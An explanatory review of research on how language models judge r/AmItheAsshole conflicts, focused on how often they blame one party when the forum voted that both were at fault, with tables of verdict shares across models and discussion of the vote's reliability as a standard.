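# One-sided blame by language models in verdicts on interpersonal conflicts

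## What does it mean for a model to give one party all the fault?

"Am I the Asshole" (r/AmItheAsshole, or AITA) is a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel they had and ask strangers whether they were in the wrong. In *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments*, Chen, Shin and colleagues (2026) put its audience at 2.8 million visitors a week. Commenters give their judgement using one of a few fixed labels, which makes the forum useful for testing large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Researchers give a model a post, ask it who was at fault, and compare its answer with the forum's.

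A model gives one party all the fault when it blames only one person for a conflict in which both were at fault. Suppose a roommate steals food for months, and the narrator of a forum post retaliates by throwing out everything on the roommate's shelf. The forum may well decide that both behaved badly, while a model declares the narrator blameless or blames only the narrator. Any count of such verdicts depends on what the labels mean, and a couple of them mean something slightly different from what their names suggest.

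### The forum and its five verdicts

A post's title starts with "AITA" or, if the narrator has not acted yet, "WIBTA" ("Would I Be the Asshole"). The forum's instructions, which The New Daily (2024) quotes, invite "any non-violent conflict" and tell people to give "both sides of the story", but the narrator writes both. The narrator should also have some reason to suspect they were in the wrong, according to the Prindle Institute (2020). Forum members call the narrator the OP, for "original poster". The other party can be one person, such as a roommate, or a group, such as a family of in-laws.

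Commenters reply with a label and a short reason. According to WHYY's *What's fueling the rise of AITA*, Beaulac settled on four main verdicts. A fifth covers posts that leave out too much information. *Normative Evaluation of Large Language Models with Everyday Moral Dilemmas* (Sachdeva and van Nuenen, 2025) takes its definitions directly from the forum, and the table closely follows their wording.

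| Verdict | Stands for | Definition | Narrator at fault? | Other party at fault? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YTA | You're the Asshole | The narrator is at fault in their situation | Yes | No, by convention |
| NTA | Not the Asshole | The narrator is not to blame and the other party is | No | Yes |
| ESH | Everyone Sucks Here | Both parties are to blame and should answer for it | Yes | Yes |
| NAH | No Assholes Here | Neither party is to blame; everyone had good grounds for what they did | No | No |
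| INFO | Not Enough Info | The narrator never clarifies details that would decide the matter | Open | Open |

By the forum's definition, NTA means that the narrator is not at fault and the other party is, though the name conveys only the first half. The definition of YTA doesn't mention the other party, so taken literally it would also cover a quarrel in which both parties are at fault. Sachdeva and van Nuenen add in their own summary that YTA means the other party is not at fault. YTA can be read as "the narrator alone" because the same list includes ESH for quarrels in which both are at fault.

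Readers also vote the comments up or down, and a comment's score is its upvotes minus its downvotes. Sachdeva and van Nuenen explain that, under the forum's rules, the verdict in the highest-scoring comment becomes the official verdict. A bot then labels the thread, after 18 hours according to Diggit Magazine's *r/AmItheAsshole*, though The Ringer (2020) gave 24 hours for the bot's early days. According to the Diggit Magazine article, the bot works out the most popular judgement across all the comments, which sounds more like a headcount. If sixty commenters write NTA and forty write ESH, but the highest-scoring comment is one of the forty, the headcount gives NTA, while the top comment, which Sachdeva and van Nuenen go by, gives ESH.

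### Turning a thread into a test

Sachdeva and van Nuenen used 10,826 posts from October 2022 to March 2023. They chose those months because, as far as they could tell, the posts were not in the models' training data, since a model trained on a thread might simply repeat its verdict. They sent each full post to seven models, with instructions that asked whether the narrator was the asshole, listed the five verdicts with the forum's definitions, and then asked for one label and a one-paragraph explanation. The models refused less than 0.1% of queries.

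Later studies reuse the design. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) ran it on 2,939 posts from early 2025, and *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) contains nearly the same prompt. In *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025) had models debate the posts and told them to return a single verdict and keep any doubts for the explanation. So a model cannot return a verdict that the fault lies 80% with the roommate and 20% with the narrator. Like a human commenter, it has to call that shared fault or assign all of it to one side.

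One real post from the 2025 test shows the labels at work. The narrator's 18-year-old sister, who has social anxiety, wanted the narrator to go into a shop and buy her emergency contraception. The shop kept the pills locked up, so someone would have to ask a member of staff. The narrator refused and told her to go in herself. The top comment on Reddit was YTA, on the ground that a pregnancy scare is no time for a lesson in confidence. The seven models, all of them old by now, used every label except INFO:

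- GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 agreed with Reddit on YTA.
- Claude Haiku and PaLM 2 Bison chose NTA.
- GPT-4 and Mistral chose NAH.
- Gemma chose ESH.

The test scores the label, but the explanation is worth reading too, because a label can be more or less one-sided than the reasoning given for it. Claude Haiku answered NTA, which blames the sister, but called her request "reasonable", which is closer to the forum's definition of NAH. Gemma answered ESH but barely criticized the narrator. These are two answers to one post, so they prove little about models in general.

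Van Nuenen and Sachdeva also let models answer freely, giving them only the post, with no list of verdicts, and having another model classify the replies. A reply that criticises only the narrator is classified as YTA, and one that criticises both parties as ESH. Their example of how a typical ESH reply opens is "Both of you handled this poorly". This rule was hard to apply. Two people who classified a sample of replies by hand agreed on 66.1% of them, and their disagreements clustered between ESH and YTA and between NAH and INFO. Agreement rose to 88.7% when the only question was whether the reply blamed the narrator at all. Forcing models to choose a label avoids this problem, but it leads to answers like Claude Haiku's.

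### The one-sided rate

Call a verdict one-sided if it is YTA or NTA. The quantity of interest is then the one-sided rate on shared-fault posts:

P(model answers YTA or NTA | official verdict is ESH)

The vertical bar means "given that". Take only the posts that the community judged ESH, ignore the rest, and find the fraction to which the model gives a one-sided verdict. Since a model returns one label per post, the rate is the sum of two parts:

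P(NTA | ESH) + P(YTA | ESH)

The first part covers errors that clear the narrator, and the second covers errors that blame only the narrator. An "error" here is a departure from the community's verdict, which could itself be mistaken. If the verdict is ESH, an NTA answer is right about the other party but wrong about the narrator, and a YTA answer is the reverse. Wrongly clearing the narrator is surely worse for someone who came for advice on their own behaviour, because they leave thinking they have nothing to apologise for.

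In an invented example, a model judges 200 posts that the community voted ESH. It answers NTA 90 times, YTA 50 times, ESH 45 times, NAH 10 times and INFO 5 times. The 140 NTA and YTA verdicts are one-sided, so the one-sided rate is 140/200, or 70%. Of those 140 errors, 64% clear the narrator and 36% blame only the narrator. The model agrees with the community on 45 posts, or 22.5%. The remaining 15 verdicts are also errors, but they are not one-sided because neither NAH nor INFO blames a single party.

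The narrator is cleared in 64% of the one-sided errors, which amounts to 45% of all the ESH posts. A model could make very few one-sided errors and still clear the narrator in nearly all of them, so how often a model picks a side has to be measured separately from whose side it picks.

With 200 posts, the 95% margin of error is about six points on either side of the 70% and about eight points on either side of the 64%. A coin toss would therefore be unlikely to produce the tilt towards the narrator in this example, though it easily could with only 30 posts.

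A model could also score a perfect 0% by answering ESH to every post, but it would then be blaming thousands of blameless narrators. A low one-sided rate is therefore a good sign only if the model does not also overuse ESH on posts where the community blamed one party or nobody.

### Why no fault is not shared fault

ESH and NAH both treat the two parties the same way, but they give opposite answers to both questions in the table. ESH means that both people should answer for what they did, while the forum's definition of NAH includes the sentence "Nobody needs to be held accountable." The Prindle Institute describes ESH as the verdict for cases where all parties did something indefensible. If the roommate stole the food and the narrator emptied the shelf, a model that answers NAH is wrong about both people, whereas a one-sided verdict would be wrong about only one.

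Researchers nonetheless merge the labels in two ways. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva group ESH and NAH as "distributed" blame, in contrast to the "concentrated" blame of YTA and NTA, although they also report the two labels separately. This grouping has some appeal for studying one-sidedness because it separates verdicts that single someone out from verdicts that do not. The second way, pooling posts that the community labelled ESH or NAH, is a problem because it combines two different errors. A one-sided answer to an ESH post clears someone the community blamed, while a one-sided answer to a NAH post blames someone the community did not. Readers cannot recover the rate of each error from a single rate over the pooled posts.

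The other grouping considers only whether the narrator is at fault. Chen and colleagues merge YTA with ESH as "at fault" and NTA with NAH as "not at fault". *Intergroup Bias Predicts Expressions of Social Judgment and Empathy* (2026) uses the same two groups and drops INFO. Both studies are about human judgements, and the grouping does them no obvious harm. But it would hide much of the one-sided blame in the invented model above. The 50 answers that blamed only the narrator would count as agreement with the community, so agreement on the ESH posts would rise from 22.5% to 47.5% even though the model's verdicts were the same. The 90 answers that cleared the narrator would still count as errors, but they would be counted together with errors on ordinary YTA posts. If a study lets the model answer only "at fault" or "not at fault", the model cannot express shared fault, and there is no one-sided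 rate to measure.

### Why overall accuracy hides the error

The usual headline figure in such tests is accuracy, the fraction of all posts on which the model matches the official verdict. It is a weighted average: for each verdict, take the share of posts that carry it, multiply by the fraction of those posts the model gets right, and add up the results. ESH posts are rare. If they make up 2% of the total, their whole contribution to accuracy is

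0.02 × P(model answers ESH | official verdict is ESH)

which can never exceed 0.02. A model that never answers ESH loses at most two points of accuracy compared with a model that gets every ESH post right and is otherwise identical. One would score, say, 80% and the other 82%, and few readers of a results table would guess that the first had missed every shared-fault quarrel in the data. The invented model with its 70% one-sided rate loses just 1.4 points to one-sided errors.

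In Sachdeva and van Nuenen's data, 76.4% of official verdicts were NTA and 17.0% were YTA. A program that printed NTA for every post would be 76.4% accurate, with a one-sided rate of 100%. A model that used only these two verdicts, both one-sided, could be up to 93.4% accurate.

A model's accuracy can fall even as it gets better at recognizing shared fault. Suppose a model starts to look harder for shared fault and catches every ESH post, which adds at most two points to its accuracy. If it also changes correct verdicts to mistaken ESH verdicts on 5% of the remaining posts, it loses 4.9 points. Its accuracy falls overall, although its one-sided rate drops to zero. Whether that is a good trade depends on what the model is for, and the accuracy figure doesn't help with that decision.

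Verdict shares, the other common way to report results, can match the community's even when the model gives its verdicts to the wrong posts. Suppose the community voted ESH on 200 of 10,000 posts, and a model also answers ESH 200 times, but never on the same posts. Both ESH shares are 2%, yet the model has recognised none of the shared-fault quarrels. To find the one-sided rate, one has to compare the model's verdict with the community's on each post and count only within the posts the community voted ESH.

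## How often does the Reddit community vote that both sides are at fault, and how good a standard is that vote?

Shared-fault verdicts are rare on the forum, though the exact rate depends on whether one counts comments or posts. *SCRUPLES* (Lourie, Le Bras and Choi, 2021) collected 32,766 posts from November 2018 to April 2019, with 626,714 judgements from the comments. In its development set, 4.8% of the judgements were ESH (everyone is at fault) and 8.9% were NAH (no one is at fault). *Analysis of Moral Judgement on Reddit* (Botzer, Gu and Weninger, 2021) counted verdicts under 7,500 posts from roughly the same years and found that 6.3% were ESH. It included only posts with at least 50 comments, which may have raised the figure, because posts whose official verdict faults the narrator, alone or with the other party, tend to draw more comments than posts that clear the narrator (Nguyen,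 Lyall and colleagues, 2022, *Mapping Topics in 100,000 Real-life Moral Dilemmas*).

All those percentages are shares of comments. ESH made up only about 2% of the official verdicts on the 2022–23 posts that Sachdeva and van Nuenen used.

| Data | Posts from | Unit | ESH | NAH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Botzer and colleagues | January 2017 to August 2019 | 1,260,818 comments | 6.3% | 7.3% |
| Lourie and colleagues | November 2018 to April 2019 | 52,433 judgements in comments | 4.8% | 8.9% |
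| Sachdeva and van Nuenen | October 2022 to March 2023 | 10,826 official verdicts | about 2% | about 2% |

The drop from 5% or 6% to 2% could have happened even if the forum was just as willing to blame both sides, because official verdicts are winner-takes-all. If 5 in every 100 commenters answered ESH in every thread, ESH would be 5% of comments and probably close to 0% of official verdicts. The effect is milder for blame on the narrator. Efstathiadis, Paulino-Passos and Toni (2022), in *Explainable Patterns for Distinction and Prediction of Moral Judgement on Reddit*, grouped ESH with YTA and found that about 25% of posts faulted the narrator by official verdict, while about 33% of comments did.

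The forum may also have changed. In the data of Nguyen and colleagues, NTA made up 65% of official verdicts in 2018 and 55% in 2019, compared with 76% in Sachdeva and van Nuenen's 2022–23 posts. Some of the difference could come from the filters, because Nguyen and colleagues kept posts with at least ten comments, while Sachdeva and van Nuenen kept posts with a score of at least 25. The 2% figure may therefore not hold for other sets of posts.

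### What a 2% share costs

Two per cent of 10,826 posts is about 217. If a model gives a one-sided verdict on half of them, the 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 217) ≈ 0.067

or about seven points either way, so a measured rate of 50% is compatible with a true rate anywhere between 43% and 57%. Finding out whose side the model takes is harder still, because only the 108 or so one-sided verdicts bear on that, and the margin grows to more than nine points. A study with 3,000 posts and the same share of ESH would have just 60 shared-fault posts and a margin of about 13 points.

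Halving the margin of error takes four times as many posts. If 2% of posts are voted ESH, reducing the margin from seven points to a little over three takes about 43,000 posts in all. A researcher can use fewer by picking ESH posts out of a large archive and leaving out most of the rest. This doesn't distort the one-sided rate, which is calculated from ESH posts only. Chen and colleagues did something similar in their study of human judgement. They wanted divided threads, so they took 105 of their 135 posts from threads in which the smaller camp held at least 30% of the verdicts.

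The archive of Nguyen and colleagues has 108,307 posts. Even if only 2% of them were ESH, it would contain more than 2,100 shared-fault posts, enough for a margin of error of about two points. But the posts end in April 2020, so a current model may well have trained on them and their verdicts. A researcher therefore has to choose between this large set and a small number of newer posts that the model probably hasn't trained on.

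### A crowd that agrees and a crowd that is split

These margins take the community's label for granted, but the same label can come from very different crowds. Take an invented thread with 50 comments: 24 YTA, 20 NTA and 6 ESH. YTA leads with 48%. Now count the blame for each person separately:

- Narrator at fault: 24 + 6 = 30 of 50, or 60%.
- Other party at fault: 20 + 6 = 26 of 50, or 52%.

More than half of the commenters blame the narrator and more than half blame the other party, but only 12% think both are at fault. If the top comment is YTA, the test counts a YTA answer as correct and an ESH answer as an error.

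It seems more accurate to call this thread a disagreement than a finding of shared fault, since 44 of the 50 commenters could have voted ESH but chose another verdict. One can still argue that ESH is the right answer, because when the votes are counted separately for each person, a majority blames each of them.

In a thread with 40 ESH comments, 5 YTA and 5 NTA, by contrast, 90% of commenters blame the narrator, 90% blame the other party, and 80% blame both. A one-sided verdict would contradict 90% of them. Threads like this one are much better evidence of whether models miss shared fault than threads in which ESH only narrowly won.

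How often a split crowd produces two majorities depends on the other labels. If nobody answers NAH or INFO, it happens whenever neither YTA nor NTA reaches half of the comments. If some people do, there is a further requirement. Write *y*, *n*, *e*, *h* and *i* for the shares of YTA, NTA, ESH, NAH and INFO. Two majorities require

*y* + *e* > ½ and *n* + *e* > ½

and adding these gives *y* + *n* + 2*e* > 1. Since the five shares sum to 1, *e* must be greater than *h* + *i*. In other words, ESH comments have to outnumber the NAH and INFO comments combined. In the development set of Lourie and colleagues, NAH alone was nearly twice as common as ESH, so double majorities are probably unusual.

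Commenters sometimes split over whether the narrator is at fault. One narrator in the Scruples corpus had kept quiet about a friend who was cheating on his wife. Seven commenters blamed the narrator, eight didn't, and nobody answered ESH. The corpus labels the other party as being in the wrong, but the label would have flipped if one commenter had switched sides. Another narrator replied to a stranger's crude request for sex by agreeing to meet and giving him the address of a Holocaust museum. That thread had 38 NTA comments, 17 YTA, 5 ESH and 2 INFO, so 69% blamed the stranger and 35% blamed the narrator. NTA is a fair label for the thread, but it leaves out the third of commenters who thought the narrator had done something wrong.

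Chen and colleagues measure division as the share of verdicts in the smaller of two groups, from 0 for full agreement to 0.5 for an even split. Because they group ESH with YTA, the measure captures only disagreement about whether the narrator is at fault. The thread with 40 ESH comments scores 0.1, and so would a thread with 45 YTA comments and 5 NTA, where most commenters think the other party did nothing wrong.

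They also record how sure the commenters sound, which a count of verdicts leaves out. In one thread, the narrator had called a friend fat after the friend called the narrator a twig. The commenters split 54% to 46% against the narrator, but only 39% of the comments against the narrator sounded certain, compared with 90% of those on the other side.

### Predicting the whole vote

Lourie and colleagues designed their task with divided crowds in mind. A model reads a post and predicts the vote distribution, that is, the share of commenters who will give each verdict. For post *i*, let *N*ᵢ be the number of judgements, *Y*ᵢⱼ the number that chose verdict *j*, and *p̂*ᵢⱼ the share the model predicted. The model's score on the post is the cross-entropy

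−Σⱼ (*Y*ᵢⱼ / *N*ᵢ) log *p̂*ᵢⱼ

and lower is better. A model that predicts 20% for each of the five verdicts scores log 5, or 1.609, on every post. Under this scoring a model loses heavily if it is confident of NTA and the crowd turns out to be split, even when NTA wins.

No model can score zero, because people disagree. To find out how low a score could go, Lourie and colleagues imagine an oracle that knows the probability of each verdict from a randomly chosen commenter but doesn't know which commenters happened to turn up. Nobody has such an oracle, so they estimate its score from the votes, and call the result the BEST performance. The estimate takes three steps:

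1. Fit a Dirichlet distribution, which is a probability distribution over sets of shares, to all the threads. Its parameters, α, describe how vote shares vary from post to post.
2. For each post, add the actual votes to α. The new distribution, Dirichlet(α + *Y*ᵢ), describes which underlying shares are plausible for that post.
3. Draw a set of shares from it, score them as if they were the oracle's prediction, and average over thousands of draws.

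The parameters work like a few imaginary votes added to each thread. Suppose α amounts to 5 imaginary votes, of which 0.25 go to ESH. A thread with 2 ESH comments out of 8 has a raw ESH share of 25%, but the estimate is (2 + 0.25)/(8 + 5), or 17%. With 50 ESH comments out of 200, the estimate is 24.5%, so the imaginary votes barely change it. The median post in the corpus has eight judgements, so for most posts the recorded split is only a rough guide to how a larger crowd would have voted.

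The estimated best cross-entropy on the test posts was 0.742. Lourie and colleagues also scored how well the models picked the winning verdict, using macro F1. This measure combines missed cases and false alarms for each verdict, then weights all five verdicts equally, so ESH counts as much as NTA. A perfect score is 1, and the estimated best was 0.707.

BERT and RoBERTa, two early language models that are now outdated, reached cross-entropies of 1.086 and 1.046 after training on the corpus, and the best version of RoBERTa reached 1.030. On macro F1, RoBERTa scored about 0.30 and the human benchmark 0.49. All three cross-entropies beat the paper's baseline of 1.609, which is very weak. Predicting the development set's overall shares for every post should score about 1.13, if the average thread resembles the total. (The paper's baseline is also of this kind, but its 1.609 comes after a calibration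 step that moves the worst predictions to a uniform guess.) Measured from 1.13, the best model covered only about a quarter of the distance to 0.742.

Lourie and colleagues had the last layer of that best version of RoBERTa output Dirichlet parameters instead of a standard classifier's single probability per verdict. A probability of 0.5 for YTA is ambiguous. It could mean a confident prediction that the crowd will split evenly, or a prediction that the crowd will be nearly unanimous in an unknown direction. Dirichlet parameters can distinguish these cases. With two verdicts, parameters of 50 and 50 mean a confident prediction of an even split, while parameters of 0.1 and 0.1 also average to 0.5 but mean that the crowd will probably be lopsided one way or the other.

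The change lowered RoBERTa's cross-entropy only from 1.046 to 1.030. On the development posts, an ordinary last layer did just as well when it was trained on the full vote shares instead of the winning verdict, so the improvement seems to come mostly from keeping the minority votes. The Dirichlet layer's advantage is that it distinguishes the two kinds of uncertainty.

The BEST estimate also relies on assumptions that fit the forum poorly. It treats commenters as independent, though they can read one another's comments before writing their own. It also assumes that the number of judgements is unrelated to which verdict people give, but Nguyen and colleagues found an average of 108 comments on YTA posts and 79 on NTA posts. The 0.742 is probably a decent guide to the amount of disagreement, but it shouldn't be taken as an exact limit.

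### Objections to the vote as a standard

The official verdict depends on one comment, and people tend to upvote comments that agree with the majority or official verdict. Chen and colleagues therefore count comments instead of upvotes. Their experiment suggests that the comments aren't independent either. They asked 2,159 people to judge two forum posts each and rate their confidence. Some participants then saw what share of forum users agreed and disagreed with them, without any arguments, while a control group did an unrelated labelling task. Everyone then judged again.

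In the control group, 5.3% of judgements weakened, meaning that the person switched verdict or became less confident. Among people who saw the split, 15.9% of judgements weakened. The effect was mainly in people who learned that they were in the minority, with 27.3% of their judgements weakening, compared with 7.9% for those in the majority. Also showing people how certain each camp was didn't increase the effect, as 12.1% of judgements weakened in that group.

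ESH is nearly always a minority verdict, so this pressure would probably reduce its share as a thread goes on. That is a guess, because participants could only say whether the narrator was at fault. The forum also shows people comments rather than percentages, and about five in six participants who saw the split kept their original judgment. Researchers could address the objection by using the whole thread. Sachdeva and van Nuenen have about 44 verdicts per post and calculate the share of each label. With similar data, a researcher could keep only the posts where ESH has both the top comment and most of the other comments. This would shrink an already small sample of 217, but the label would be much better evidence that the community blamed both sides.

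Sachdeva and van Nuenen point out that Reddit users are younger, more male, more liberal and more educated than the general population, and assume that this forum's users are similar. In *Intergroup Bias Predicts Expressions of Social Judgment and Empathy*, Hou, Daumé and Rudinger linked 126,716 comments to commenters who had given their gender and age in their own posts. Women wrote 81% of those comments, which makes the assumption about gender look doubtful, although people who disclose such details may not be typical of the forum.

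Hou and colleagues tested whether commenters go easier on narrators who share their gender or are close to them in age. They controlled for the post's topic, length and score, and for differences between individual posts and commenters. Commenters were 3.2 percentage points more likely to clear a narrator of their own gender. The likelihood also rose by about one point each time the ratio between the two ages shrank by a factor of 1.5 (for instance, when a 20-year-old commenter judged a narrator aged 20 rather than 30), but this effect faded among older commenters.

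Commenters who shared the narrator's gender were 5.4 points more likely to side with the narrator when the other party was of a different gender. When both parties were of the same gender, there was no detectable effect. This looks like taking sides by gender, and it is the paper's most worrying finding for anyone who uses the vote to measure one-sidedness in models.

The effect is still small. In a thread of 50 comments, 5.4 points amounts to fewer than three comments, which could change the verdict in the 24–20–6 thread but not in the one with 40 ESH comments. Hou and colleagues also cite a causal analysis by Betti and colleagues (2025) that found no gender bias in the forum's judgements. Both findings can be true, since a forum could treat male and female narrators alike overall while individual commenters favour their own gender. Neither finding settles whether people are less willing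 to vote ESH when the narrator resembles them. Hou and colleagues merged ESH with YTA in their main analysis and dropped it, along with NAH, when they brought in the other party.

Another objection to the vote is that commenters get only the narrator's side. Sachdeva and van Nuenen add that people who feel wronged are more likely to post than people who have done something obviously immoral, which helps explain why NTA is so common. The one-sidedness matters less when comparing models with people, because both receive largely the same account. But narrators sometimes edit a post in response to comments, so the model may receive a text that the early commenters never saw. Lourie and colleagues recovered the original texts from a bot that preserves them, and discarded posts whose originals they couldn't recover. Commenters can also ask the narrator questions, and a model that receives only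 the post doesn't get the answers.

Because only the narrator tells the story, an ESH verdict's blame on the narrator is also better supported than its blame on the other party. The narrator chose what to include and how to put it, and readers still found fault with them, while the other party had no chance to reply. A model that answers NTA to an ESH post therefore disagrees with the crowd about the narrator's fault, where the crowd's evidence is strongest, whereas a YTA answer disputes only the blame on the other party.

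Sachdeva and van Nuenen note that forum members use "asshole" as a placeholder for whoever is at fault, while one model they tested seemed to reserve it for people who deserved the insult. A model that reads the word literally could give a different verdict from the forum's even when it agrees about who is to blame. Researchers can reduce this risk by putting the forum's definitions in the prompt, as Sachdeva and van Nuenen did, though that evidently didn't solve the problem for every model.

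The most serious objection is that a vote can't make anyone guilty. Chen and colleagues state that even a crowd of independent and diverse people wouldn't necessarily be right about a moral question, and Lourie and colleagues warn that one community's norms may be inappropriate for another. Both points are correct, so a one-sided rate measures only how often a model departs from the judgement of a particular group of people. That is still worth knowing when the group is close to unanimous. If 50 strangers hear only the narrator's version and 40 of them still think that both people behaved badly, but a model clears the narrator, the most likely explanation is that the model missed something.

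## How often do models blame one party across all posts?

The one-sided share is the fraction of all posts that get a verdict of NTA or YTA. The forum's official verdicts had a one-sided share of 93.4% in the 2022–23 posts that Sachdeva and van Nuenen used, so a model that picks a side nine times out of ten is not unusual. Like any verdict share, the one-sided share can't replace the one-sided rate on shared-fault posts.

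Two sets of results include all five verdicts for models judging alone. They cover ten models, all now old, and the share of one-sided verdicts ranges from 14% to 95%.

### Seven models from 2023 and 2024

Sachdeva and van Nuenen ran each model over all 10,826 posts three times with its default settings, except for GPT-4, which they ran only twice because of the cost. These are the percentages from the first run:

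| Judge | NTA | YTA | NAH | ESH | INFO | One-sided share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forum (official verdict) | 76.4 | 17.0 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 2.4 | 93.4 |
| PaLM 2 Bison | 88.1 | 7.3 | 2.7 | 1.8 | 0 | 95.4 |
| Claude Haiku | 86.9 | 8.3 | 1.3 | 3.5 | 0.05 | 95.2 |
| GPT-4 | 75.0 | 12.7 | 6.5 | 5.7 | 0.1 | 87.7 |
| GPT-3.5 | 55.3 | 31.3 | 0.5 | 10.5 | 2.4 | 86.6 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.5 | 79.3 | 15.1 | 5.1 | 0 | 79.8 |
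| Gemma 7B | 60.8 | 14.7 | 0 | 24.5 | 0 | 75.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 7.6 | 6.2 | 39.4 | 35.5 | 11.3 | 13.8 |

For GPT-4, the main text of the preprint gives NAH and ESH shares of 0.06% and 0.05% and describes them as markedly lower than the forum's. These figures are evidently fractions printed as percentages, because they would make the five shares add up to less than 88%, and the appendix, which lists every run, gives 6.5% and 5.7%. GPT-4 actually answered ESH nearly three times as often as ESH was the official verdict.

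PaLM 2 and Claude Haiku blamed one party about two percentage points more often than the forum, entirely because they almost never answered INFO (not enough information). The forum gave that verdict to 2.4% of posts. Without INFO verdicts, the one-sided share is 95.7% for the forum, 95.5% for PaLM 2 and 95.2% for Claude Haiku, and none of the seven models exceeds the forum. Six of the seven also answered ESH more often than the forum, and PaLM 2 answered it slightly less often.

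Whether models seem more one-sided than people depends on whether they are compared with official verdicts or individual comments. An official verdict reflects only the winning opinion, whereas a model's answer is a single opinion, more like a single comment. ESH and NAH together made up about 14% of the comments counted by Botzer and colleagues and by Lourie and colleagues. They made up 12.2% of GPT-4's answers and 11.0% of GPT-3.5's, but only 4.8% of Claude Haiku's and 4.5% of PaLM 2's. By this standard, GPT-4 was about as one-sided as an ordinary commenter, while Claude Haiku and PaLM 2 were much more one-sided.

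The comparison with comments is rough, because the comments date from 2017 to 2019 and the posts in the table from 2022 and 2023. It still seems fairer than a comparison with the official verdict for judging a model's general tendency to take sides, though the official verdict is better for judging whether a model got a particular post right.

### Models that overuse ESH and NAH

Mistral 7B has by far the lowest one-sided share, but most of its ESH verdicts differ from the official ones. It answered ESH on more than 3,800 posts, while the forum did so on a little over 200. Even if Mistral gave ESH on every post that the forum voted ESH, at least 94% of its ESH verdicts were on posts with a different official verdict. The same calculation gives a minimum of 91% for Gemma, 80% for GPT-3.5, 63% for GPT-4 and 40% for Claude Haiku. The true figures are higher unless the models gave ESH on all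 the posts that the forum did, which is unlikely.

Verdict shares also put a ceiling on accuracy. For each verdict, a model and the forum can agree on no more posts than the smaller of their two shares, so

agreement ≤ Σᵥ min(*m*ᵥ, *c*ᵥ)

where *m*ᵥ is the model's share of verdict *v* and *c*ᵥ is the community's. For Mistral the sum is 7.6 + 6.2 + 2.1 + 2.1 + 2.4, or 20.4%. Llama 2 could reach at most 21.7%, although its one-sided share of 79.8% looks respectable. Llama 2 blamed the narrator alone in nearly four posts out of five and hardly ever answered NTA, the forum's usual verdict.

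Only Mistral seemed to reserve the word "asshole" for people who deserved the insult. This would explain its many NAH verdicts, but it explains the ESH verdicts much less well, since a judge who thinks the insult too harsh for one person would probably not want to apply it to two.

Mistral may also have used ESH and NAH for posts it couldn't classify. It began its answer to the post about emergency contraception by stating that the situation did not meet the criteria for any of the other labels, so it arrived at NAH by elimination. If it often chose ESH and NAH this way, its ESH share would be a poor measure of how often it judged that two people had behaved badly. However, one answer is weak evidence that it did.

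Gemma, by contrast, answered ESH on about a quarter of posts but almost never NAH or INFO. It therefore blamed somebody in nearly every conflict, and it often blamed both people where the forum blamed one. As with its verdict on the emergency contraception post, some of its ESH verdicts may overstate what its reasoning supports.

The three models whose verdict shares differed most from the forum's, Llama 2, Mistral and Gemma, were small open models with about 7 billion parameters each (the numbers a model learns in training). Sachdeva and van Nuenen chose small versions because they had limited computing power. This makes it hard to tell whether the unusual shares resulted from how the three companies trained their models or were typical of small models of that period. I would be surprised if the larger versions had behaved the same way, but the study didn't test them.

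### The most contested posts of early 2025

In their later study of debates between models, Sachdeva and van Nuenen tested three newer models on posts that had divided the forum. They started from 3,272 posts from January to March 2025, collected up to 100 direct replies to each, and calculated the share of comments that gave each verdict. They then ranked the posts by the entropy of these shares,

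−Σⱼ *p*ⱼ log *p*ⱼ

where *p*ⱼ is the share of comments with verdict *j*, and kept the top 1,000. Entropy is zero if all the commenters agree and reaches its maximum of 1.609 if the five verdicts are equally common.

Entropy measures how much the commenters disagreed, not whether they blamed both parties. The invented thread with 24 YTA, 20 NTA and 6 ESH comments has an entropy of 0.97, while the one with 40 ESH comments out of 50 has 0.64. The ranking therefore places the first kind of thread higher and may have excluded some of the clearest ESH posts.

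Each model judged all 1,000 posts alone three times before any debate. The table shows the average of the three runs, which never differed by more than two points on any verdict.

| Model | NTA | YTA | NAH | ESH | INFO | One-sided share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 76.2 | 5.8 | 8.6 | 9.2 | 0.2 | 82.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 51.6 | 15.1 | 14.7 | 18.4 | 0.2 | 66.7 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 26.6 | 39.1 | 9.5 | 24.5 | 0.2 | 65.7 |

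GPT-4.1 blamed only one party on 82% of these posts, even though they were the ones the forum's users disagreed on most. Claude and Gemini did so at nearly the same rate, about two thirds, but Gemini blamed only the narrator more than twice as often as Claude did.

The forum's 2% share of ESH verdicts allows a rough estimate for posts selected for disagreement, though it doesn't apply to them directly. If 2.1% of the original 3,272 posts had an official verdict of ESH, as in 2022–23, that would be about 69 posts. Even if all 69 made the top 1,000, the forum's ESH share there would be only 6.9%. GPT-4.1's share is a little above this ceiling, while Claude's and Gemini's are far above it. For the forum to match Gemini's 24.5%, at least 7.5% of the original posts would have to be ESH, more than three times the earlier share. That would be a very large change, even though the forum's verdicts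 do shift over the years.

So Claude and Gemini probably answered ESH much more often than it was the official verdict. It is less clear that they overused it than that Mistral did, because ESH can be a reasonable answer when the crowd is split, whatever the official verdict. Mistral gave its ESH verdicts across a whole sample of ordinary posts, and the crowd was not split on most of those.

Sachdeva and van Nuenen also ran DeepSeek-V3.2 on the 1,000 posts, but only in debates. It gave one-sided verdicts about 94% of the time and answered ESH on fewer than 2% of posts. These figures don't belong in the table because a prompt that announces a debate can change the verdicts by itself. Gemini's ESH share fell to about 7% before it had seen anything from its opponent. GPT-4.1 is a better comparison because it was given the same kind of prompt. Its opening verdicts were one-sided 83% of the time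 against Claude and 89% against Gemini, both below DeepSeek's rate.

van Nuenen and Sachdeva used a wider set of 2,939 posts from the same three months, which they didn't select for disagreement. Across their four models, GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen 2.5 72B, NTA made up 55.6% of verdicts on the original posts. They also mention that Qwen rarely used the verdicts in between full blame and full innocence, which suggests a high one-sided share. The posts differ from those of 2022–23, so it would be wrong to put the 55.6% beside the older models' NTA shares and infer that models have become harder on narrators.

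### Why the latest studies don't extend the tables

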